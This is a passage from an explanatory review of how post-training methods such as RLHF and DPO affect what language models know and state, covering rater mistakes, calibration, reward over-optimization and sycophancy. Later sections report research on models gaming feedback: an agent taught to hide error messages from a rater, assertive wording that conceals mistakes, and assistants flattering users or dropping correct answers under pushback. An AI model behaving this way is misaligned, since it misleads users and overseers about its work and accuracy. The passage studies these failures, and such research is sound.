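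PaLM 2 never gave the right answer to "Where is Benedict located?" (Hubbard County), so one study classed that fact as unknown. Asked about Scott McGrew's work, the model most often gave wrong answers such as "film director", but its randomly sampled answers sometimes included the right one, "journalist", so the study classed that fact as weakly known. Of all the facts tested, 36% were unknown, and for 24% the model's most probable answer was always right.

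A model could guess a common job like journalist by luck, and it might store a fact that none of the prompts elicits. But the "unknown" label was largely reliable. After training on other facts, PaLM 2 answered at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly.

### The case that pretraining supplies the knowledge

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a model of the same name, a 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA trained to imitate just 1,000 good answers, mostly from web forums and the how-to site wikiHow. The training used no comparisons and no reinforcement learning. Raters compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, and found LIMA's at least as good in 65% of cases. They found LIMA's answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases.

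LIMA could plan trips and speculate about alternate history, which requires more knowledge than its thousand fine-tuning answers could contain. Zhou and colleagues therefore proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with people. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis.

The experiment supports only part of that. Raters judged overall quality, and the experiment didn't test whether LIMA could be taught new facts. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) similarly objects that such results show light training can work to a degree, but not how much of ordinary post-training is superficial.

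In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) made the hypothesis measurable by looking for the shortest computer program that reaches a given score on a task when it can use the model. Their tasks covered mathematics, translation and following instructions, and for some of them a program of 151 kilobytes was enough for strong results. Like Morris and colleagues' 13 parameters, that is far too little to hold the skills themselves. But it could hold about 120,000 facts that each take up as much space as the lighthouse's step count of 417, so a small change to a model can contain many new facts.

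Another approach compares models internally before and after post-training. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) gave a model the false statement "The city of Seattle is in France" and replaced some of its internal numbers with those it had computed for the true statement "The city of Paris is in France". If the model then judged the Seattle statement true, the replaced numbers were in a part of the model that matters for the fact.

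For Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, the maps of these places before and after full post-training correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements. Numbers from the original model nearly always worked in the post-trained one, but the reverse often failed. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of knowledge and also develops new ones. The matching maps don't show whether post-training adds facts, because a model could store a new fact in the same place as the old ones.

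### Storing with text, eliciting with preferences

Yamamoto and Kawahara tried to do the two jobs in separate stages. They began with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 265 stories and articles. For the storing stage, they continued pretraining the model on 449 million tokens of synthetic text that restated, in many phrasings, how the people and things in the stories were related. The model's score on multiple-choice questions about the stories, answered from memory, rose from 41.2% to 56.2%.

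For the eliciting stage, they built about 52,600 preference pairs. In each pair, the preferred answer was a reference answer that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had written from the source material, and the rejected one was the Llama model's own answer to the same question. When GPT-5-mini checked the rejected answers, about two thirds were factually right, though this method would make more sense if they were wrong. In one pair, both answers said that Charlie, the last man on Earth, finds the Chrysler Building's grandeur hollow, and they differed only in wording and length.

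Ordinary DPO lowers the probability of the rejected answer even when both answers are correct, so the model becomes less likely to state a correct fact as well as to use the rejected wording. The same could happen when human raters choose between two correct answers.

Yamamoto and Kawahara's remedy is to reverse the preference in pairs that differ only in style, and to give the reversed pairs a weight of

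w = p / (1 − p)

where p is the share of pairs whose rejected answer is wrong. They illustrate it with five pairs, two with a factual difference and three that differ only in style. Each pair pushes the model one unit towards the preferred style, and the two factual pairs also push it one unit each towards the right facts. Ordinary DPO therefore moves the model five units in style and two in fact. Dropping the three style-only pairs would still leave two units of style. With p at 2/5, w is 2/3, so reversing those three pairs contributes −3 × 2/3 = −2 units of style. This cancels the 2 units from the factual pairs and leaves only the push towards the facts.

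They also tested the method on 8,819 facts that had changed over time, such as the footballer Brian Kidd's move from Manchester United to Arsenal in 1974. The model had to give the team that matched the period in the question.

| Training | Stories, best point | Stories, end of training | Changed facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further pretraining | 41.2% | – | 8.6% |
| Further pretraining only | 56.2% | – | 88.5% |
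| Then ordinary DPO | 56.0% | 54.6% | 73.8% |
| Then style-debiased DPO | 59.2% | 58.0% | 98.2% |

The result is stronger for the changed facts, where 85% of the rejected answers were right and ordinary DPO undid part of what the model had learned. Two other models showed the same contrast. For Google's Gemma4-E2B, most of the rejected answers were wrong and ordinary DPO did little harm, which fits the explanation.

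The gain on the stories is less reliable. Over three training runs, the best scores averaged 58.6%, but the final scores averaged 56.8%, and one run ended below the starting point. Yamamoto and Kawahara estimate that reaching 59.2% by further pretraining would have taken about 409 million more tokens, roughly forty times what the preference stage used. They base this estimate on a single point on a curve and the best score from one run.

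The cancellation also depends on the simplifying assumptions that the pushes from style and fact add together and that the push from style is the same in every pair. Even then, it holds only at the start of training and on average over all the pairs. In practice the style did change, and answers about the stories grew from an average of 28 words to about 200 at the best point. Some of the gain may come from these longer answers, because the model now recalled the plot before choosing. Before style-debiased DPO, when asked why a character called Baxter couldn't use his own bathroom, the model simply picked "It was out of order". Afterward, it first described a locked door meant to stop him leaving the ship, then correctly chose that he was trying to sneak off.

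Yamamoto and Kawahara argue that the second stage draws out facts the model already stores rather than adding new ones, since ordinary DPO used the same reference answers and brought no gain. This is reasonable but not conclusive, because the preference pairs and the tests covered the same stories and the same changed facts. The model could have learned some facts from the reference answers, and the damage from ordinary DPO could have hidden that learning. A cleaner test would leave some facts out of the preference stage and check whether answers about them improve too.

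### How much the penalty protects

The penalty for moving away from the reference model gives a theoretical reason to expect little change in what a model stores. The ideal trained model must do at least as well on the penalised objective as the reference model, which pays no penalty. Its gain in average reward, Δr, must therefore cover the penalty, so

KL(π*, π₀) ≤ Δr / β

Yamamoto and Kawahara turn this into a bound on storage. If S is the share of facts a model stores, then

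|S(π) − S(π₀)| ≤ L × √( KL(π, π₀) / 2 )

The bound assumes that storage depends on the weights only through the probabilities the model gives to answers, and that storage changes by at most L times as much as those probabilities do. Nobody has measured L. If L were 1 and the divergence were 0.02, the share of stored facts could change by at most ten percentage points. But with OpenAI's β of 0.02, a reward gain of 1 allows a divergence of up to 50, and the bound then permits any change. The bound also describes the ideal model, which real training can overshoot.

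### Teaching a model new facts

Further training can store new facts in a model when the training text contains them. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained a small Qwen model to answer 8,000 questions whose answers it already stored and 8,000 whose answers it didn't. The model learned 95% of the new answers.

They then trained only the model's attention layers, which pass information between tokens. The model still learned to answer in the right format but picked up just 1% of the new facts. When they trained only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, it learned 94% of them. A developer can therefore teach a model how to answer while adding almost no facts.

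Kaplan and colleagues also trained the model with a penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of itself, much like the penalty used in RLHF. The model learned the new facts almost as well as it did without the penalty. So such a penalty doesn't by itself prevent a model from storing new facts, and the content of the training text seems to matter more.

DPO can also add a fact if the preferred answer states it. *Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Adapted Direct Preference Optimization* (Rozner et al., 2024) uses it to change single facts. Yamamoto and Kawahara say the method uses the old fact as the rejected answer. This avoids the problem they had with rejected answers that were correct, because the model is supposed to stop giving the old fact.

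Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) argue in *PretrainRL* that models get rare facts wrong because common ones crowd them out. If web text mentions Brand A's red shoes a thousand times as often as Brand B's blue ones, a model may learn to write "red" after "shoes are" whatever the brand. They therefore combined ordinary next-token training on the right answers with DPO, using the model's most frequent wrong answers as the rejected ones. DPO was meant to make those wrong answers less likely and so leave more probability for the right ones.

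They recorded how often the model's answer was right and how often the right answer was anywhere among its 50 leading candidates. These are the results for Qwen3-4B on two sets of questions, PopQA and one based on Wikidata:

| Training | PopQA: right | PopQA: in top 50 | Wikidata: right | Wikidata: in top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 31.6% | 20.7% | 67.0% |
| DPO only | 9.7% | 18.1% | 33.8% | 47.5% |
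| Next-token training only | 30.0% | 60.4% | 37.4% | 79.3% |
| Both | 37.7% | 66.4% | 46.2% | 79.0% |

DPO alone helped on the Wikidata questions, where the right answer was usually among the candidates already, and hurt on PopQA, where it usually wasn't. On both sets it reduced the share of questions with a right answer among the candidates. DPO therefore seems to have drawn out knowledge the model already had, while next-token training added right answers that had been missing from the candidates. DPO rewards only a wider gap between two answers, and as Liu and colleagues point out, when the right answer is very improbable, DPO can widen the gap by making the wrong one even less probable.

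Finding the right answer among a model's ranked candidates is only a rough sign that the model stores the fact. Asked what Yungay is the capital of, the model ranked "Yungay Province" 29th. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence of latent memory, but the model could produce the same answer by adding "Province" to the name in the question. Training also seems to have used the test questions themselves, in which case the scores measure memorising. The answers came from databases, but a person's written correction could supply the same kind of text.

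### What new facts cost

To find out what happens to the rest of a model's knowledge, Gekhman and colleagues made training sets of equal size with different shares of facts the model didn't know. They trained PaLM 2 to imitate the short answers in each set and tested it on facts that were in none of them.

PaLM 2 learned the unknown facts much more slowly. It did best on the test after 5 to 10 passes through the training data, when it could reproduce most of the known answers but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it could reproduce them all, and its test score had fallen. A simple formula fitted the scores well:

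accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the number of known examples the model has learned, divided by the size of the training set, and U is the same fraction for unknown examples. If half of the set is unknown, a model that has learned only the known half would score about 40.6%. Learning the other half too would lower its score to 36.4%.

When every training example was unknown to the model, its accuracy on facts it had reliably produced before fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes through the training data. Accuracy also fell on types of question that weren't in that data, so training on where places are could worsen answers about who founded a company.

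The most useful training examples were facts for which PaLM 2's most probable answer was correct only some of the time. Training on those gave a test score of 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for facts it always got right. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that pretraining supplies most of the knowledge, but that later training teaches more than style because the choice of examples affects how well the model uses what it stores.

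Developers can avoid much of the damage by stopping training early or removing examples of facts the model doesn't know. Kaplan and colleagues reduced it while keeping the new facts, by penalizing the model for drifting from an earlier copy of itself. In their experiments, ordinary training on a mixture of known and new facts lowered the model's accuracy on other facts it had stored by about 15 percentage points. With the penalty, accuracy fell by about 2 points.

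### Learning to guess

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that training a model to imitate answers beyond its knowledge teaches it to guess. Suppose a person who has climbed the lighthouse writes "417" as a demonstration. If the model already stores the number, it learns to state what it stores. If it doesn't, it learns to produce a plausible number when asked for one. But if the person writes "I don't know" instead, a model that does store the number learns to withhold it. The person therefore needs to know what the model stores to choose the right answer to write.

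Rewards get around this because they apply to the model's own answers. Say a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs c points. A guess with probability p of being right then earns, on average,

p − c × (1 − p)

which is above zero only if p is greater than c / (1 + c). If a wrong answer costs 3 points, guessing pays only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right. The rater has to recognise wrong answers but doesn't need to know what the model stores. The model does need some internal sign of how certain it is, and the success of Tian and colleagues' confidence-based training suggests that models have one.

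If a test doesn't penalize wrong answers, guessing never scores worse than admitting ignorance. A model that would name the right president one time in five scores 20% by guessing and zero by saying it doesn't know. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that common tests score answers this way and so reward guessing.

Demonstrations can teach a model to say when it lacks an answer, if they match the facts it stores. Gekhman and colleagues used "I don't know" as the answer to each training question that PaLM 2 could not already answer. The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Out of every 100 questions, that is about 36 right answers and 22 wrong ones, compared with 43 right and 57 wrong when it answered everything. Longer training did not change its accuracy on the questions it answered.

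Kaplan and colleagues tested whether learning to guess explains the loss of stored facts. They invented places and taught a model which country each belonged to. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes. Training on 10,000 new facts lowered the model's accuracy on real places by 10.3 percentage points when the names were realistic, but by only 2.1 when they were codes. With a million new facts, accuracy fell by 39 points with realistic names and by no more than 4 with codes. All the invented places were equally unknown to the model, so both kinds should have done similar harm if it were mainly learning to guess.

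Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mostly interfere with stored facts about similar things. For example, teaching a model that Bergadena is in Greece can make it place Milan there too. Gekhman and colleagues had leaned towards Schulman's explanation, because in their experiment the harm spread to seemingly unrelated questions. Both explanations can be right, because Kaplan and colleagues counted only errors on questions the model used to answer correctly, while Schulman's argument is mainly about questions whose answers it never stored.

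### Whether a corrected fact spreads

A rater who corrects one answer would like related answers to change too, but the correction may not carry over even to the same fact in reverse. Berglund and colleagues (2024) report in *The Reversal Curse* that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". Training on "the lighthouse at the harbour has 417 steps" makes the number more probable after the description, but nothing in the loss directly makes the description more probable after the number. The model might then fail when asked which lighthouse has 417 steps.

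A correction that only elicits a stored fact should spread further. Web text states who South Africa's president is with the name first in some places and the office first in others. It also mentions many consequences of who holds the office, so the model may already store those too. None of the experiments above compared how far the two kinds of correction spread.

Adding a new fact can also displace an older one that is still true of its own period. ROME and MEMIT write single facts directly into a model's weights. Yamamoto and Kawahara cite tests in which models edited this way almost always gave the new fact when the question named its period, but gave the old fact for its own period only about 2% of the time. A model edited to place Brian Kidd at Arsenal in 1975 would usually fail to place him at Manchester United in 1970, even though the correction didn't concern that year.

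Yamamoto and Kawahara's model answered both kinds of question well, but it didn't have to work out the consequence. Their training text stated the old and new facts separately, with and without dates, and paraphrased each statement ten times. A person correcting a model may likewise have to write out the consequences that matter.

Models can give newly learned answers to the wrong questions. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes research in which such answers became more probable even in irrelevant contexts. Yamamoto and Kawahara saw something similar in Qwen3-8B. During style-debiased DPO, the model lost some correct answers about dated new facts, and in 72% of those cases it gave the answer to a different training case instead.

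## What raters miss or get wrong

A rater who counts the steps in a lighthouse may miscount. If there are 417 steps and the rater writes "416", training pushes the model towards 416 just as hard as it would have pushed it towards 417, because the loss depends only on the rater's answer. Feedback conveys what raters believe, so it makes a model more accurate only where those beliefs are right.

### Mistakes that average out and mistakes that don't

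Suppose raters compare a true and a false answer about whether coughing can stop a heart attack. If they all know that it can't but pick the wrong answer by mistake 40% of the time, a majority of 101 raters will still choose the true answer about 98% of the time. If 60% of raters believe the myth and vote for it, a majority of 101 will choose the false answer just as often.

When 60% of labels favour the false answer, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in that answer's favour. With 100 labels, the estimate is typically off by about 0.2, which leaves some doubt about the gap. With 10,000 labels, it is off by about 0.02, so the extra labels reduce that doubt without correcting the reward model's error.

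Training against that reward can also exaggerate the majority's preference. In the ideal solution for RLHF, a gap of 0.41 multiplies the odds of the false answer by exp(0.41/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If a model starts with both answers equally likely and β is 1, it gives the false one 60% of the time after training, which matches the share of raters who preferred it. With β at 0.1, it gives the false answer 98% of the time, and with OpenAI's value of 0.02, it does so practically always.

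Real groups of raters make both kinds of mistake. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) gives a formula for how far the average of n people's judgements will be from the truth:

average squared error = μ² + γV + (1 − γ)V/n

Here μ is the bias everyone shares, V is the variance of individual judgements, and γ is how strongly people's errors are correlated, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. Only the last term shrinks as the group grows. Suppose visitors guess the number of steps in the lighthouse, and their guesses run 10 too low on average, with V at 400 and γ at 0.25. The squared error averages 500 for a single guess and 203 for the mean of 100 guesses, and it stays above 200 however many visitors guess.

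Raters can make the same mistakes for many reasons. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists common misconceptions, false memories and cognitive biases. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that working conditions during labelling also shift many raters' judgements at once.

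Developers can't assume that careless raters' answers cancel out, because those answers can lean one way. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the least consistent raters from data on whether content was harmful, and the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Harm is partly a matter of values, so this figure may not apply to questions of fact.

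### Confident wording hides errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how well ordinary raters notice factual errors. Crowd workers checked news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions for ten kinds of error, and a separate group rated the overall quality of the same responses from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most. Factual errors lowered it much less, so training a model on such ratings discourages refusals more than factual errors.

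In a second experiment, hidden instructions made the models write in different styles, such as authoritative or cautious and uncertain. Crowd workers again looked for errors, and Hosking and colleagues checked 300 of the answers themselves. These are the shares of answers that each group marked as containing a factual error, leaving out refusals:

| Style of answer | Crowd workers | Researchers |
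|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive answers, while the crowd raters found the fewest there. The crowd raters reported errors at more than half the researchers' rate for cautious answers, but at about a tenth of the researchers' rate for assertive ones.

The researchers' figures come from roughly 60 answers per style, so the differences between styles in that column are uncertain. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims to get wrong. Hosking and colleagues combined several raters' marks by taking the most common one, at least in the first experiment. If each rater has only a 30% chance of spotting an error, a majority will usually miss it, so part of the gap may come from this method. But the method alone wouldn't explain why the gap grew with assertiveness.

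Crowd workers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, at a typical rate of over £13 an hour, which works out at less than three minutes per pair. Professional fact-checkers needed about nine minutes for one short biography. But Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with unlimited time still missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries.

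First impressions may also affect how raters judge facts. When Hosking and colleagues showed raters an answer that belonged to a different question, the raters marked it as less factual, although they were told to judge facts regardless of the question. Quality ratings rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68), so a model can earn better ratings by sounding surer. Llama-2-Chat, an RLHF model, sounded more assertive than other models with similar quality ratings. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence because the models differed in many other ways.

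### Agreement and expertise

OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. Agreement depends heavily on what people judge. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement among Hosking and colleagues' raters was 0.94 on whether an answer was a refusal but only 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error. Raters can recognize a refusal just by reading the answer, but they need knowledge or research to find a factual error.

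Experts can be more consistent. In *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 102 published researchers compared answers to scientific questions after an hour of training. A second expert from a similar field agreed with the first 82% of the time, and researchers who judged the same pair of answers again at least two weeks later gave the same verdict 94% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's, because the questions and voting options differed. Agreement also doesn't establish accuracy, since raters can share the same false belief.

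What expertise can add is clearer from how raters respond to citations. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from the public on answers by models that search the web. They used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the claim, and estimated how citations affected an answer's chances of winning a vote. Supporting citations had a positive effect of 0.285, and irrelevant ones had almost the same effect, 0.273. In SciArena, where the raters were experts, the effect was 0.155 for supporting citations and −0.154 for irrelevant or contradicting ones.

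*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the SciArena votes and found that researchers preferred answers that drew on more varied sources but had fewer citations overall. These findings are correlations, and the public asked about everything from shopping to sport, so the two groups differed in more than expertise. Still, a reward model trained on the public's votes could easily learn to reward references whether or not they support anything.

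According to *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), language models agreed with trained human coders more than crowd workers did when classifying texts. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) examined conversations in which experts judged a reply dismissive of someone's feelings. In 48% of them, at least one crowd worker thought the reply validated the person's emotions or showed understanding, whereas no two experts ever disagreed in that way. The percentage would rise with more crowd workers per conversation, so it doesn't mean that a typical worker was wrong half the time.

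### What happens to a model's confidence

Disagreement among raters could show a model which questions are uncertain, but preference training tends to discard this information. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that pretrained models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but that instruction training and RLHF make calibration worse even when accuracy improves. The usual failure is overconfidence, according to *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026).

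The mathematics suggests why. Suppose a model can't tell which of two answers is right, but the first is right in 70% of such cases. Under the loss used for imitation, −log of the probability given to the right answer, the model does best on average by giving the first answer a probability of exactly 70%. If training instead rewards right answers with one point, a model that gives the first answer with probability q earns

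0.7 × q + 0.3 × (1 − q)

on average, which is highest when q is 1. So the reward pushes the model to give the first answer every time, and only the penalty for leaving the reference model holds it back. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes a similar explanation, "preference collapse", in which a model trained on preferences ignores alternatives that may be correct.

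*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares different ways of training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same data. Imitation left the model well calibrated, while reinforcement learning and DPO made its calibration worse. In the DPO pairs, the preferred answer was always the training label, and the rejected one was a wrong label or a blank. Preference training can therefore damage calibration even when nobody has misjudged an answer. Raters' preference for assertive wording is a separate problem.

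Asking an instruction-trained model to state its confidence in words can give a better calibrated estimate than its probabilities do. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* cites a 2023 finding to that effect, but also later work that found the stated confidence tended to be too high.

### Close calls and hidden differences

If raters split almost evenly between two answers, a reward model gives them nearly equal scores. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, points out that an even split can arise because the answers are about equally good or because the raters didn't look closely enough to see the difference. He describes a rater's choice with the formula

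ln( P(a beats b) / P(b beats a) ) = d + k × Δ

where Δ is the difference in reward that the rater would see after careful study, k is how much attention the comparison gets, and d is any habit that has nothing to do with quality, such as picking the first answer. Ordinary reward modelling assumes that d is 0 and k is always the same.

One pair of answers might differ slightly in clarity, with Δ at 0.1 and k at 1. Another pair might differ greatly because one answer recommends a dangerous dose in its last paragraph. Δ is 2 for this second pair, but few raters read that far, so k is 0.05. k × Δ is therefore 0.1 for both pairs, and if raters' habits play no part, the better answer in each wins 52.5% of the time.

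Low attention also makes labels far less useful. By Xing's bound, identifying the better answer with at most a 5% chance of error takes at least 325 labels when k × Δ is 0.1. If raters gave the dangerous dose their full attention, the bound would be two labels.

When raters pay more attention to some comparisons than others, the fitted ranking can be wrong even if most raters prefer the better answer in every pair. In Xing's example, answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. A could be a correct but long technical explanation, B a short answer with a small slip, and C a short answer with an obvious blunder. Raters skim any comparison that involves A, so A beats B and C only 52.5% of the time each. They easily see that B is better than C, and B wins 62% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of these comparisons gives A a score of about 0.27, B 0.33 and C 0. It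 ranks B first because B beat C by a wider margin than A did, although most raters who compared A with B preferred A.

Neither more comparisons nor a larger reward model can fix this, because comparisons measure only the total, d + k × Δ, and many combinations of habit, attention and reward give the same total. Xing proves that for any proposed rewards and levels of attention, some set of habits would make them fit the data perfectly.

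There is still little evidence that this happens in practice. If a lead is the logarithm of the odds of winning, the Bradley–Terry formula requires A's lead over C to equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. Xing checked this in about 15,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models. The leads differed from these sums by more than chance would explain, so a single set of scores probably couldn't have produced the votes. But the differences were small, and the votes came from many people asking different questions, which can produce such differences even when every voter pays attention.

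He also reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Their choices conveyed almost nothing about the size of the difference, but their response times varied with it, averaging 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Recording how long raters take might therefore help developers tell close calls from careless judgments, though judging text is much more complicated than judging bars.

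### Judging from a partial view

Sometimes raters can't tell a good result from one that only looks good, however carefully they look. Casper and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that people trained by judging flat images of it. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, because from that angle it seemed to be grasping the object. Similarly, people who rate a chatbot's answer often haven't seen the web pages it used.

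Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF learns in such cases. The rater sees some evidence, forms beliefs about what might have happened, and judges by the average value of those possibilities:

apparent value = sum over possible events of (rater's belief in the event × its true value)

RLHF favours the behaviour that looks best to the rater. Lang and colleagues prove that if this behaviour isn't actually the best, and the best behaviour doesn't look as good to the rater, the model must show at least one of two failures. In deceptive inflation, the model looks better than the best behaviour would because it makes the rater overestimate it more. In overjustification, the model gives up real value to stop the rater from underestimating it. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees. DPO has the same problem.

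In the paper's main example, an AI agent installs a graphics driver and can then try to install a second program. The rater sees only a log. Installing both is worth 11 points, stopping after the driver is worth 1, and a failed second installation that appears in the log is worth −4. The agent can also suppress error messages. Suppose a failure hidden this way is worth −9, because the rater would hate not being told about it. Hiding the failure makes the log look exactly as if the agent had stopped after the driver.

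If the rater sees such a log and thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure, its apparent value is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−9) = −1. That is better than the −4 for an honest failure. If the second installation succeeds half the time, the options compare as follows:

| What the agent does | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to install and logs any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries to install and hides any errors | 1 | 5 |
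| Stops after the driver | 1 | −1 |

RLHF therefore teaches the agent to hide its errors. With these values, it would stop doing so only if the rater thought the chance of a hidden failure was above 50%.

A rater's suspicion can also make an agent's behavior worse. In a second example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, but the agent can choose to produce a long log that the rater would rather not read. If the rater tends to assume that a missing message means the agent did nothing, RLHF teaches the agent to produce the log to prove it did the work.

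### When the true reward can be recovered

A developer who knew exactly what raters believe on seeing each log could correct for those beliefs. Lang and colleagues show that raters' comparisons would then be enough to determine the value of everything that might have happened, up to an added constant, unless the rewards could change without changing the apparent value of any possible log.

Such a change exists in the first example. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so raters' choices reveal only the average value of the two cases. If raters consider both equally likely, an average of 11 fits true values of 11 and 11, but it also fits 0 without suppression and 22 with it. A developer who settled on the second pair would again train the agent to hide errors. The second example has no such change, so a developer with a perfect model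 of the rater's beliefs can recover the true values.

Lang and colleagues tested the correction with simulated raters in four versions of these examples. Ordinary RLHF never produced the best behaviour, while the corrected method produced it in three. They attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the comparisons had not been enough to determine the true values.

Lang and colleagues also prove that when the comparisons determine the values, a small error in the model of the rater's beliefs causes only a small error in the result. But those beliefs differ from person to person, and in complicated situations people don't form beliefs about everything that might have happened. The researchers suggest modelling only what raters expect about the features that matter to them, such as whether the program works.

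## When models learn to win approval

Training a model on raters' judgments makes it more likely to give answers they rate highly, including wrong ones that seem right. Hosking and colleagues found that crowd workers overlooked more errors in confident answers, so a model could raise its score just by sounding more confident, which is often easier than becoming more accurate.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Here it takes the form of over-optimization, which means training a language model so hard against a reward model that the reward score rises while the real quality of the answers falls.

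### How a rising score can hide falling quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out a simple case in which a reward model's score is an answer's true quality plus a random error. Choosing high-scoring answers then favours good answers, but also answers whose error happens to be large and positive. If quality and error are independent, follow bell curves and average zero,

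expected quality = score × V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of the true quality and E is the variance of the error. If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 4 has an expected quality of only 2. Half of any improvement in the score is then an illusion, but the other half is real, so more training would still help.

Quality falls only if the reward model's errors get worse as the answers change. Suppose that, among the answers raters compared, longer ones were better because they explained more. The reward model learns to favour length. Training then produces answers longer than any the raters saw, and their scores keep rising even though the extra length has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues had seen this in other experiments, where models wrote very long answers when short ones would have been better.

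Measuring the effect with people would take an enormous number of judgements, so Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as the truth. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they marked the one with the higher score as preferred. They used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest for testing.

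They then optimised a language model's answers against the smaller reward models in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. In both cases the true score rose at first and then fell. These formulas fitted the true score:

best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

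reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

R is the improvement in the true score, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The numbers α and β depend on the reward model, and this β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. A larger α makes the true score rise faster at first, and a larger β makes it start to fall sooner.

Under the best-of-n formula, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, the true score is highest when picking the best of about 150 answers, and the gain disappears at about 24 million answers. Under the formula for reinforcement learning, the true score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gain disappears at about 2.7 times that distance.

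Bigger reward models and more comparisons led to higher true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. The language model's size mattered less than one might expect, since true scores peaked at almost the same divergence for versions with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters.

The usual safeguard, a penalty for moving away from the reference model, helped only by making training stop earlier. At any distance from that model, the true score was the same with or without the penalty, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

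Every label in this experiment was correct by definition, so the fall in quality came entirely from the reward model's failure to reproduce them. Gao and colleagues point out that raters' mistakes also cause over-optimization, an effect their set-up doesn't capture.

Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's verdicts as a substitute for the truth. A simple quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the effect and may have made it worse. As *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes, Gao and colleagues didn't find an explicit law for how the curve changes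 with the number of comparisons, so a developer can't use their formulas to work out how many labels to buy.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to put what its user or rater wants to hear ahead of the truth. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants for it: two versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Meta's Llama 2.

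- When asked to comment on an argument, poem or mathematical solution, the assistants were more positive if the user claimed to like it or to have written it.
- When the user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised, and sometimes switched to a wrong answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer of 2020, then changed its answer to India.
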